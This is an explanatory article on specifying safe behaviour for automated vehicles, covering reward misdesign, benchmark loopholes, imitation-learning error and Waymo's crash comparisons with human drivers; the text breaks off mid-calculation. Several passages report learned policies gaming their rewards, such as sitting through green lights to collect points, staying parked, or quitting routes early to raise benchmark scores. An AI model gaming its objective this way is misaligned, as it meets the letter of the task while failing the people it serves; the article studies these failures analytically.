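# Defining safe driving for automated vehicles: why "avoid collisions" is not enough, and how selected training data can teach safe conduct

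## Specifications, driving policies and training data

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver while it is engaged. If its only instruction is to avoid collisions, it can comply by never leaving its parking space. The parked car will never drive into anyone, but it won't take anyone anywhere either. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists other aspects of a good drive that this instruction leaves out: progress towards the destination, time, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car.

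Excessive caution can also do harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that behaviour meant to be safe can raise the risk to other people by holding up emergency vehicles.

A parked car also scores well for comfort in a widely used driving benchmark. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA that includes a comfort score. The scoring program divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts those in which acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) stay within limits derived from human driving. A stationary car passes every second. Across eight driving models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent stationary, and the models that got stuck most often ranked as the most comfortable. Programming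 errors added to the problem by failing stretches of ordinary driving, but fixing them alone would not have solved it. The correlation fell to 0.06 only when the researchers also counted comfort per metre driven.

### What a specification is

A specification is any statement of what a system should do. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three levels. The ideal specification is what the designers want. The design specification is what they write down, usually a simplified stand-in for the ideal. The revealed specification is what the system does when it runs. For the parked car, the ideal specification is something like "take people where they want to go, safely, lawfully and in reasonable time", the design specification is "avoid collisions", and the revealed specification is staying parked.

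That car is working as specified. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome, and attributes the problem to the task description, not the learning algorithm. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. A better algorithm does not fix this problem and may make it worse, because it can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

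A specification can be a rule, such as a minimum distance to the car in front, or a score that adds points for progress and subtracts them for hard braking. It can be a legal standard, like the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care in acts that could harm others. It can also be a set of examples to copy. With examples, the designer doesn't have to describe good driving in words, but examples too can fail to capture what people want. Rudner and Toner cite a tool for rating job applicants that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had hired. Amazon wanted the tool to find strong candidates, but it reproduced the gender disparity in the company's past hiring.

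In practice, developers mix these forms. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes the system used by the self-driving truck company Aurora. Many times a second, the system proposes a range of manoeuvres, ranks them and follows the highest-ranked one. Engineers write some requirements directly into the system, for instance that the truck must not leave the roadway. Most of the ranking comes from recordings of expert drivers. When a situation is so rare that no good recordings exist, people label simulated versions of it.

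### From sensors to a trajectory

Engineers commonly divide automated driving into sensing, planning and acting, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) do in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Sensing is detecting what is around the car, planning is deciding what to do, and acting is carrying out that decision through the steering, throttle and brakes. In a learned system, a neural network does the planning and often much of the sensing. The policy is the function that turns what the car senses into what it does next.

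Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, built a small driving policy. Twenty times a second, it takes in the last quarter of a second of camera images, readings from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), the car's speed and acceleration, and 25 points marking the lane ahead. It outputs values for throttle, brake and steering.

Most recent research systems instead output a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds, which a controller then follows. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that trajectories are preferred because software can check them against road edges, obstacles and comfort limits, whereas a bare steering command is hard to interpret or constrain.

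The driverless-taxi company Waymo uses written rules to check a driving policy learned from data. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. A separate layer then checks each trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a hard backstop. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the model in Waymo's commercial fleet as trained end to end, like those of Tesla and Wayve, meaning that all its parts are adjusted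 together towards the final driving output.

### Learning by imitation and by reward

Imitation learning, one of the two main ways policies acquire their behaviour, trains a policy to copy demonstrations, which are recorded stretches of driving. In the notation of *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training looks for the policy π that minimises the average of L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ)) over all the examples, where oᵢ is what the car sensed in example i, yᵢ is what the driver did, and L measures the difference between the driver's action and the policy's.

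That formula contains no term for safety. The policy is trained to copy the driving in the recordings, careful or not, so the recordings are in effect the specification and their make-up matters. Kieto's training set was about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. The collection procedure balanced left turns, right turns and straight runs, but 89% of the resulting examples showed the car going straight and only 2% showed any braking. A step meant to remove ambiguous examples also removed some of the moments when a car enters a turn. Data curation means choosing what a policy trains on, whether by filtering, weighting, labelling or adding examples.

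Another weakness of copying is that two trajectories can be equally far from the expert's even when one is smooth and the other has needless braking and acceleration, as Yang and colleagues point out. Guan and colleagues note that the recorded trajectory is only what one driver did on one occasion. A different one might have been just as good.

The alternative is to score the driving with a reward function, a formula that gives points to each step of a drive. Training then searches for the policy π that maximizes J(π), the expected total over a whole drive. The policy can try actions that no driver demonstrated, usually in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody. But somebody has to turn every quality that matters into a number and decide how much weight it gets. Knox and colleagues use the motionless car, among other imaginary drives, to test whether published reward functions get such comparisons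 right.

Many developers now use the methods in sequence. The policy first learns basic driving by imitation. A later stage, which Yang and colleagues call post-training, refines it with rewards, comparisons between pairs of trajectories, or corrections from a stronger model. Often a penalty keeps the refined policy from differing too much from the one learned by imitation.

### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and accumulating error

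In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded situations, and the tester scores its plans without letting them change what happens next. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what it encounters next, as on a real road. Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and for years they provided much of the evidence about learned driving.

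Results on recorded scenes and in simulation can differ widely. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four models were scored on single four-second plans made from recorded scenes, and they succeeded on 86–95% of turns under a strict rule. Six models drove turns themselves in photorealistic simulators. Under a more lenient rule, they passed 36% on average, and the best passed 68%. Replays of the original human drives passed 88–100%. In about nine out of ten failures, the car hit no other vehicle; most often it left the road or struck something fixed beside it.

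Open-loop scores still correlate somewhat with closed-loop driving. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, the rank correlations ranged from 0.66 for basic grounding in the scene to 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

Part of the gap comes from accumulating error. Demonstrations mostly show situations that a competent driver got into. A small steering mistake takes the car slightly off the line that such a driver would have held, into a position with fewer training examples, so the next decision is more likely to be wrong and to carry the car further off. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that if a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert visits, its total cost over a drive of T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The T is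 squared because there are T occasions for a first mistake, each with probability ε, and in the worst case the car never recovers and incurs a cost at every remaining step, of which there may be nearly T.

Kieto's policy makes 1,200 decisions a minute. Suppose one in 100,000 is a mistake. If no mistake led to others, a one-minute drive would contain 0.012 mistakes on average. The worst-case formula gives an upper limit of 14.4.

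That is an upper limit, and a car that can recover from its mistakes does much better. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy drives, an expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, the labelled situations are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training on driving logs raised that to 51%, and a closed-loop stage with DAgger raised it to 76%. Leaving out the examples labelled in situations the policy had reached lowered the pass rate by nine points, so these examples account for only part of the gain.

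A slow build-up of error does not explain every failed turn either. Gao and colleagues observed that cars also drift on straight roads, but most models steer back. Successful and failed attempts at a turn usually looked alike until the car was inside the junction. For the three models they examined most closely, rotating the car by 4° at the entry, towards that model's vulnerable side, caused it to fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. When they slightly corrected the heading of the plans in a set of failed turns, the car passed about half of them. Averaging over all moments in a drive hides the fact that a small error can cause failure at some moments but not at others.

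Closed-loop tests also need checking. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes replaced a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. With this override turned off, the driving score of one much-cited model, UniAD, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of another, VAD, hardly changed. Under the standard settings, a dummy model that used no sensor data and drove along the route at a constant speed had scored 48.6.

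### Instructing a machine and judging a fleet

People often confuse the question of what to tell an automated vehicle to do with the question of how to judge afterwards whether a fleet of them is safe. Instructions must determine what a car does at a given moment, for example when there is a cyclist ahead and a certain amount of room to pass, whereas judging a fleet requires looking at the outcomes of a great many trips. Waymo reports more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million driverless miles. That figure is evidence about the fleet's safety, but it does not help a planner decide whether to overtake the cyclist.

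Collisions per mile are a useful measure of safety for a fleet that has driven a long way, but avoiding collisions is a poor instruction on its own, because a car can comply by staying parked. The measure also comes too late to guide the initial design, since a designer needs instructions for the car before it has driven any miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers in the United States at about one per million hours. They calculated that a developer would have to drive about 30 million miles to have evidence of matching that rate and 30 billion to show a rate a thousand times lower, and would have to start again after each change to the planning software. They concluded that developers need rules fixed in advance. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles has passed the first figure but is far short of the second.

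There are four main answers to what safe driving requires. The first is that an automated fleet is safe if it crashes less often and less severely than human drivers do. The second relies on formal rules. For example, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes a scheme that breaks safety down into checkable conditions and aims to prove mathematically that a car meeting them avoids collisions. The third comes from law and uses the standard of a careful and competent driver, a skilled, attentive and law-abiding human who drives better than the average driver. The fourth is to select demonstrations of good driving and train a policy to imitate them.

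## Why "avoid collisions" fails as an instruction

Each of these answers supplies something that "avoid collisions" leaves out. The most obvious omission is the destination. But even if a passenger names one, "drive there and avoid collisions" doesn't settle many of the decisions a planner has to make on an ordinary drive.

### What the instruction leaves open

Every trip carries some chance of a crash, so a car allowed no risk would never drive. The instruction "avoid collisions" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. On an icy morning, someone might drive to the chemist for urgent medicine but not for a snack. Knox and colleagues observe that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather, which amounts to setting a limit on risk.

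The instruction also does not rank one collision as worse than another. A car that cannot stop in time may have to choose between clipping a plastic bollard and hitting a cyclist, and both are collisions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) identifies the same gap in the simplest scoring formulas, which deduct a fixed number of points for any crash, so a bump at walking pace loses as many points as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

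A car can also avoid a collision by luck while driving dangerously, for example by overtaking on a blind bend when nothing is coming or passing a stopped school bus when no child steps out. Scientific American's *Redefining “Safety” for Self-Driving Cars* discusses a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017. According to media reports, an Uber test car was doing 38 mph in a 40 mph zone, alongside two lanes of stationary traffic. A driver turning left across the road could not see into the Uber's lane and hit the car at the junction. The essay argues that a human in the Uber's position might have noticed the blocked view and slowed down. On most days nobody would have been turning, and the same driving would have seemed safe.

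An automated car can also cause a crash without being in it. If it brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag, the driver behind may swerve into the next lane and hit a van. A rule that counts only the car's own collisions would miss this crash. Scoring rules can also penalize a car for a crash it didn't cause. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy in the simulator CARLA, which counts it as the policy's failure when another vehicle hits its car from behind. These crashes were one of the policy's two main kinds of failure, and they typically happened after some other car had run a red light.

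Finally, the instruction gives no guidance on what to do after a collision. If a car has knocked down a pedestrian who is lying partly beneath it, pulling over would clear the lane but could injure the person again. Training often omits this stage too. In eight of the ten studies that Knox and colleagues examined closely, a collision ended the simulated drive, so the policy could not learn what to do next.

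### The Las Vegas shuttle

On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas stopped for a truck, but the truck hit it. The shuttle, built by the French company Navya, was carrying seven passengers and an attendant on its first day of passenger service.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, the truck was reversing into an alley when the shuttle's sensors detected it at 45 metres. The shuttle began to slow at 30 metres and was programmed to stop 3 metres from any obstacle. At 3.1 metres, with the shuttle moving at less than 1 mph, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The attendant and passengers waved at the truck driver, who kept reversing. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre struck its bodywork. Nobody was hurt, and both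 vehicles stayed in service.

Vanian (2017) reported in *Self-Driving Bus Crashes on its First Day in Las Vegas* that city officials said the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do". They were right if "avoid collisions" means "do not drive into anything", but if it means "do not be in a collision", the shuttle failed, and the instruction did not specify what else it should have done. The Scientific American essay asks why the shuttle did not honk or back up, though it notes that the shuttle may not have had room to reverse.

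The attendant could have sounded the horn from a hand-held controller, but the controller was in a storage compartment. The NTSB named this lack of ready manual control as a contributing factor. It gave the probable cause as the driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle, which he had seen coming, would stop far enough away for him to finish. The shuttle stopped three metres away, which kept it from hitting the truck but did not leave the truck enough room to manoeuvre. Choosing a better stopping place would have required predicting what the driver was trying to do and what he expected of the shuttle.

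### Turning the instruction into a number

To train a policy by reward, engineers must decide how many points to deduct for a crash. In a 2021 preprint and a 2023 journal version, Knox and colleagues examined how researchers had done this. They surveyed 19 papers, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail, writing to the researchers for missing information. They also devised eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward function. Failing any of the first five in the table means the function has a fault, and the other three flag possible faults.

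| Check | Sign of trouble | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a style of driving instead of for results | Clearly present in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference ordering | People agree that one drive is better, but the other scores higher | 7 of 9 testable reward functions |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 testable reward functions |
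| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour earns points | No catastrophic case; in one racing study, cars kept to the middle of the track at the expense of a better line |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the score | All 10 papers studied in detail |
| Redundant attributes | The same outcome counts twice | No count reported |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the formula until the policy drives acceptably | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
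| Incomplete description | The paper omits details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping means adding or deducting points as hints, usually to speed up learning. These hints can make driving less safe. In one paper, the car lost points for changing lanes, which would discourage it from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip. They presumed that any reasonable set of people would prefer the parked car. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten papers' tasks, so that left nine reward functions to test. Seven scored the crash higher, although one of those came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

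The reward function published with CARLA shows how this can happen. It gives one point per metre of progress. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashes halfway has collected 500 points for distance and, by the researchers' estimate, 3 for gaining speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage, which it could earn back by advancing a fiftieth of a millimetre. It finishes with 501 points, while the parked car has none.

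### The break-even crash rate

A reward function can rank the parked car above the crash and still be far too lenient, because few drives are certain to end in a crash. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how likely success must be for driving to score as well, on average, as staying parked. Let G be the total score of a drive and p the probability that it succeeds. With probability 1 − p, it ends in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked score equally when

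G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

If the chance of success is higher than this, driving scores better. If it is lower, staying parked does. A crash rate in kilometres is easier to judge than a probability. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers the full distance, and the one that ends in a crash covers half of it, so

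km per crash = ([p/(1 − p)] + 0.5) × trip length.

If a 10 km trip scores 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing, driving and staying parked score equally when the chance of arriving is 100/110, or about 0.91. That is ten successful trips per crash. Counting the crashed trip as half, the distance per crash is 10.5 × 10 km, or 105 km. A policy that crashed every 110 km would therefore score better than staying parked.

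Suppose the designers want driving to be worthwhile only if the car goes at least 500,000 km between crashes. That is 49,999.5 successful trips for each crash. Since each successful trip earns 10 points, the penalty for a crash must be 499,995 points. The penalty has to increase almost exactly in proportion to the required distance between crashes.

The two published reward functions that had passed the preference check did badly here. One, for crossing a junction, gave 1 point for success, deducted 10 for a collision and took off 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Over a crossing of about 20 metres, it broke even at one crash per 110 metres. The stricter one deducted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. That looks severe, but its trips were about 40 metres long and a stationary car lost points until time ran out, so it broke even at about one crash per kilometre. (The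 article prints a crash score of −516, which omits the effect of speed. The full formula gives about −2,342 and agrees with the article's final result.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16–17-year-old drivers in the United States. They took police-reported collisions for that age group, which had the worst record, and multiplied the risk by 37 to account for alcohol. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as these drivers and still be worth deploying.

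These results depend on assumptions, especially about trip length, which Knox and colleagues sometimes had to guess. But even a tenfold error would not eliminate a 2,000-fold gap. A fairer objection is that these policies drove only in simulators, where a crash hurts no one and a low penalty can help a policy learn early in training. The findings describe research practice before 2021 and don't show how developers of commercial driverless cars weigh a crash.

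### Later reward functions and their loopholes

Some later reward functions have the same faults. Jaeger and colleagues designed a reward for CARLA that mainly gives the car up to 100 points for how much of the route it completes. A collision ends the drive and subtracts one point. A car that crashes halfway therefore scores about 49, while a parked car gets nothing from route completion, so this reward also fails the preference check.

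Yet the policy trained on this reward hit fewer pedestrians and vehicles than the two other reward-trained policies in the comparison. Its driving score was 64, against 22 and 7 for the others. Crashing forfeits the rest of the route, so the reward strongly favors careful driving once a trip is under way. But it gives no reason to decline a trip that is too dangerous to make, which matters little in a simulator where the car must always drive but would matter on an icy road.

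*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) ranks collisions in its reward, which gives 25 points for success and takes away 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road also loses 15 points, so the reward penalizes swerving onto an empty verge as much as hitting a pedestrian and more than hitting a car. If only these final points count, a car breaks even when it hits one pedestrian or cyclist for every 1.1 trip lengths driven. Further points for speed and progress let it hit them even more often and still break even.

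Other faults appear only once a policy has learned to exploit them. Jaeger and colleagues tested a popular reward that gives points for matching a target speed. The target is zero at a red light, so a car waiting there keeps collecting points. CARLA's lights have long reds and short greens, and the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down when approaching green lights.

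More recently, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by self-play, in which copies of a policy drive the simulated cars and learn from each other's behaviour. They too found that policies exploited the reward at traffic lights, and the reward gave no incentive to stop at stop signs.

Benchmark scores can have loopholes as well. CARLA's official driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty that shrinks with every infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that on long routes it can pay to give up early. If x is the fraction of the route completed, L its length in kilometres and I the factor by which infractions shrink the score per kilometre, the expected score is roughly

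100 · x · I^(xL).

Each extra kilometre adds to x but also multiplies the score by I. For their model, with I = 0.43 and routes of about 10.3 km, the formula peaks after 1.18 km. When they made the model stop for good after about 1.5 km, its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, even though it completed 11% of the route instead of 69%. They proposed penalizing the rate of infractions instead of the running total, so that finishing the route always scores best.

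*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on a score derived from human ratings, modified to close two loopholes. The official version compares a planned trajectory with human-rated ones only at three and five seconds, so the plan can deviate from them in between without penalty. It also uses whichever rated trajectory gives the highest score, so a policy can learn to match the easiest one. The training version checks every second and takes a weighted average across the rated trajectories.

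Even a reasonable scoring formula can give misleading results when implemented in software. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) audited NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans made from recorded scenes. Under one documented software set-up, a planner that always drove straight ahead, with no information about other road users, scored 79.6, while the recorded human driving scored 74.0.

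The cause was an unstable calculation that sent simulated cars, including the human's, kilometres off course. NAVSIM does not penalize a planner for failing a requirement that the human driver also failed, so nearly every plan got credit for staying on the road. A diagnostic calculation that avoided the instability scored the human 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. The fault did not appear with other versions of the same software libraries, so this audit does not discredit every NAVSIM result, but it does show the value of testing a safety score on an obviously unsafe planner.

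### Adding terms and raising the penalty

An engineer could reply that designers can fix all these faults by adding the missing terms, closing each loophole as it appears, and raising the crash penalty until the break-even rate is as strict as society wants. The indifference formula supports the point about the penalty, since designers can get any crash rate they choose by setting the penalty to match.

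Researchers have already proposed many extra terms. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a crash penalty that depends on severity with a continuous risk penalty, such as one that grows as the time to a likely collision shrinks. The continuous penalty would also apply to danger that doesn't lead to a crash. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a risk term that draws on formal safety models.

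Some evidence suggests that such terms affect what a policy learns. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared policies trained on three rewards and found that continuous safety terms generally increased a policy's attention to other road users. In the 16 scenarios where the policy reacted most to risk, this attention rose by 77% under threat. But the researchers picked those scenarios because the reaction was strong, and across a wider set of 31, the average correlation between risk and attention was a modest 0.29. Greater attention to a hazard also doesn't necessarily mean that the policy will slow down for it.

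Adding a new term to the reward can also bring back the original problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a bonus that some researchers give for every moment without a collision, but a car can earn this bonus indefinitely by staying parked.

#### Outcomes that are hard to define

Some missing outcomes are difficult to express as numbers. Awarding a car points for the share of the route it covers, for example, is an imperfect way to score progress. Knox and colleagues imagine one service that always drops passengers halfway and another that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50% progress, yet most people would prefer the second. Passenger comfort is even harder to score, because a car that brakes safely but later than a person would can frighten its passengers without exceeding a limit on acceleration.

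Adding terms to the reward also does not guarantee that good driving will carry over to new conditions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies on a simple reward, covering the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and on a richer one that added comfort and lane-keeping. Policies trained on either reward rarely caused collisions among cars driven by similar policies, but this did not carry over to traffic governed by a standard car-following formula. The extra terms did not make up for the lack of variety in the training traffic.

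#### Whose interests count

Passengers, cyclists, residents, regulators and the vehicle's owner want different things, and combining their interests into a single score requires weighing them against each other. A passenger late for a flight may be willing to pass a cyclist more closely than the cyclist would accept. Knox and colleagues note that the proper weights may differ between regions, and even between trips in the same car.

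One suggestion is to express every outcome of driving in money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A common unit makes outcomes easy to add up, but somebody still has to decide what value to put on frightening a pedestrian or delaying an ambulance, and whose willingness to pay should set the price.

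Designers could also rank the goals instead of weighting them, so that a lower goal counts only when the higher ones are satisfied. If avoiding collisions comes first without qualification, the best choice is again to stay parked, because every trip adds some risk. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a ranked system that avoids this by giving each goal a threshold. Designers have to set these thresholds by hand, so they must still decide how much risk to accept.

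#### Policies that learn not to move

A large crash penalty can also stop a policy from learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes often, so if the penalty is large enough, the quickest way for it to improve its score is to stay still. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection. Jaeger and colleagues give two examples of rewards that favour standing still, although neither involved an especially large penalty. The first reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road, so in traffic that reacts to the car, the best strategy was never to move. The policy trained with it still learned to drive, because its training also included imitation and because replayed traffic would run into a stationary car. The second reward was more complex and gave points for being in the right position and facing the right way. With one change to the training settings, the policy got stuck not driving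 on many routes.

Designers can work around this. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), each simulated car gets a random collision weight between 0 and 3 during training, and the policy receives that weight as an input. After training, the researchers fix the weight at 3 to select careful driving. They also use a small time penalty to discourage stalling, but as printed it applies only while the car is moving or accelerating, so a fully stationary car incurs no penalty.

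These methods can get a policy moving, but even a very large penalty has no direct effect on what the policy learns from a batch of trips without a crash. In the 10 km example, a policy at the stricter break-even rate crashes about once in 50,000 trips, so a batch of 1,000 simulated trips would contain no crash about 98% of the time. To learn from dangerous situations, the policy has to encounter them more often than it would in ordinary driving, so somebody has to choose which ones to include.

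## The view that safety means fewer crashes

Regardless of how a developer instructs a car, others can judge the results by counting the people hurt and comparing the total with that for human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

The case for counting crashes is that it measures the harm people care about. About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and the point of safer driving is to reduce that number. Injuries also leave records with police and insurers, so outsiders can check a company's figures without seeing its software or agreeing on what good driving looks like. If a car signals early, brakes gently and keeps to every speed limit but still keeps hitting cyclists, the count will show it. A parked car doesn't automatically count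 as safe either, because it covers no miles and so has no crash rate to compare.

Some supporters also argue that automated cars should go into service even if they are only 10% safer than human drivers, because more people would die if deployment waited for better ones. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) credits a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves with popularising this idea.

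### Building a fair comparison

Comparing a company's reported crashes per mile with police figures would be misleading, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported.

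To deal with this, Waymo's published method compares outcomes that both sets of records capture reasonably well: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a serious injury or death. It includes these crashes regardless of who was at fault and counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside Waymo's car.

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because people crash more often in dense districts, it weights each area's crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose Waymo drove 80% of its miles downtown, where human drivers have five crashes per million miles, and 20% in a suburb where they have one. The human benchmark would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1, or 4.2 crashes per million miles.

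The next step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the police-reported rate is divided by 0.68, which raises the human injury rate by 47%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

The comparison also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. An automated car that travels 100 miles and collides with someone outside its fleet has done no worse, yet its crash rate per mile would be twice as high. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human-driven ones.

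Some mismatches remain. The human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. If a driver swerved around a braking Waymo and hit a van, the comparison would not include that crash.

### Results from Waymo's fleet

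Waymo's own researchers have done most of this work. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) gives the paper's main result as 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The paper also sorts crashes into eleven types, and the biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

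Waymo has since extended the analysis to 271.3 million miles, driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Corrected for under-reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | Yes |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | No |
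| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | No |

These figures correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from the benchmark, and about 3 serious ones, compared with 58. In announcing the results, Waymo assumed at least one injured person per crash and reported the difference of 841 injury crashes as "at least 841 people" spared an injury. That number is an estimate that depends on the benchmark.

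The result does not depend heavily on the under-reporting correction. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison uses no correction and gives a reduction of 82%.

The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against 404 expected. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of all their injury crashes. The published totals do not separate crashes in which Waymo's car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

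The IIHS study, published in July 2026, is an independent check. Its researchers collected crash reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes when the automation was not engaged. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS also found that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

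The two analyses agree less on individual cities. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, was in San Francisco, but IIHS found a reduction of only 35% there when it counted all police-reportable crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The studies count different crashes over different periods, so their results don't contradict each other, but the overall figures are more reliable than those for individual cities.

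IIHS also had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The strong evidence that an automated fleet can beat human drivers by this measure comes from one company.

### How many miles a death rate takes

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough. A short calculation shows why. Let λ be the human death rate per mile and n the number of miles a fleet drives. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and deaths occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be

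P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse, this chance must be 5% or less, which requires

n ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ.

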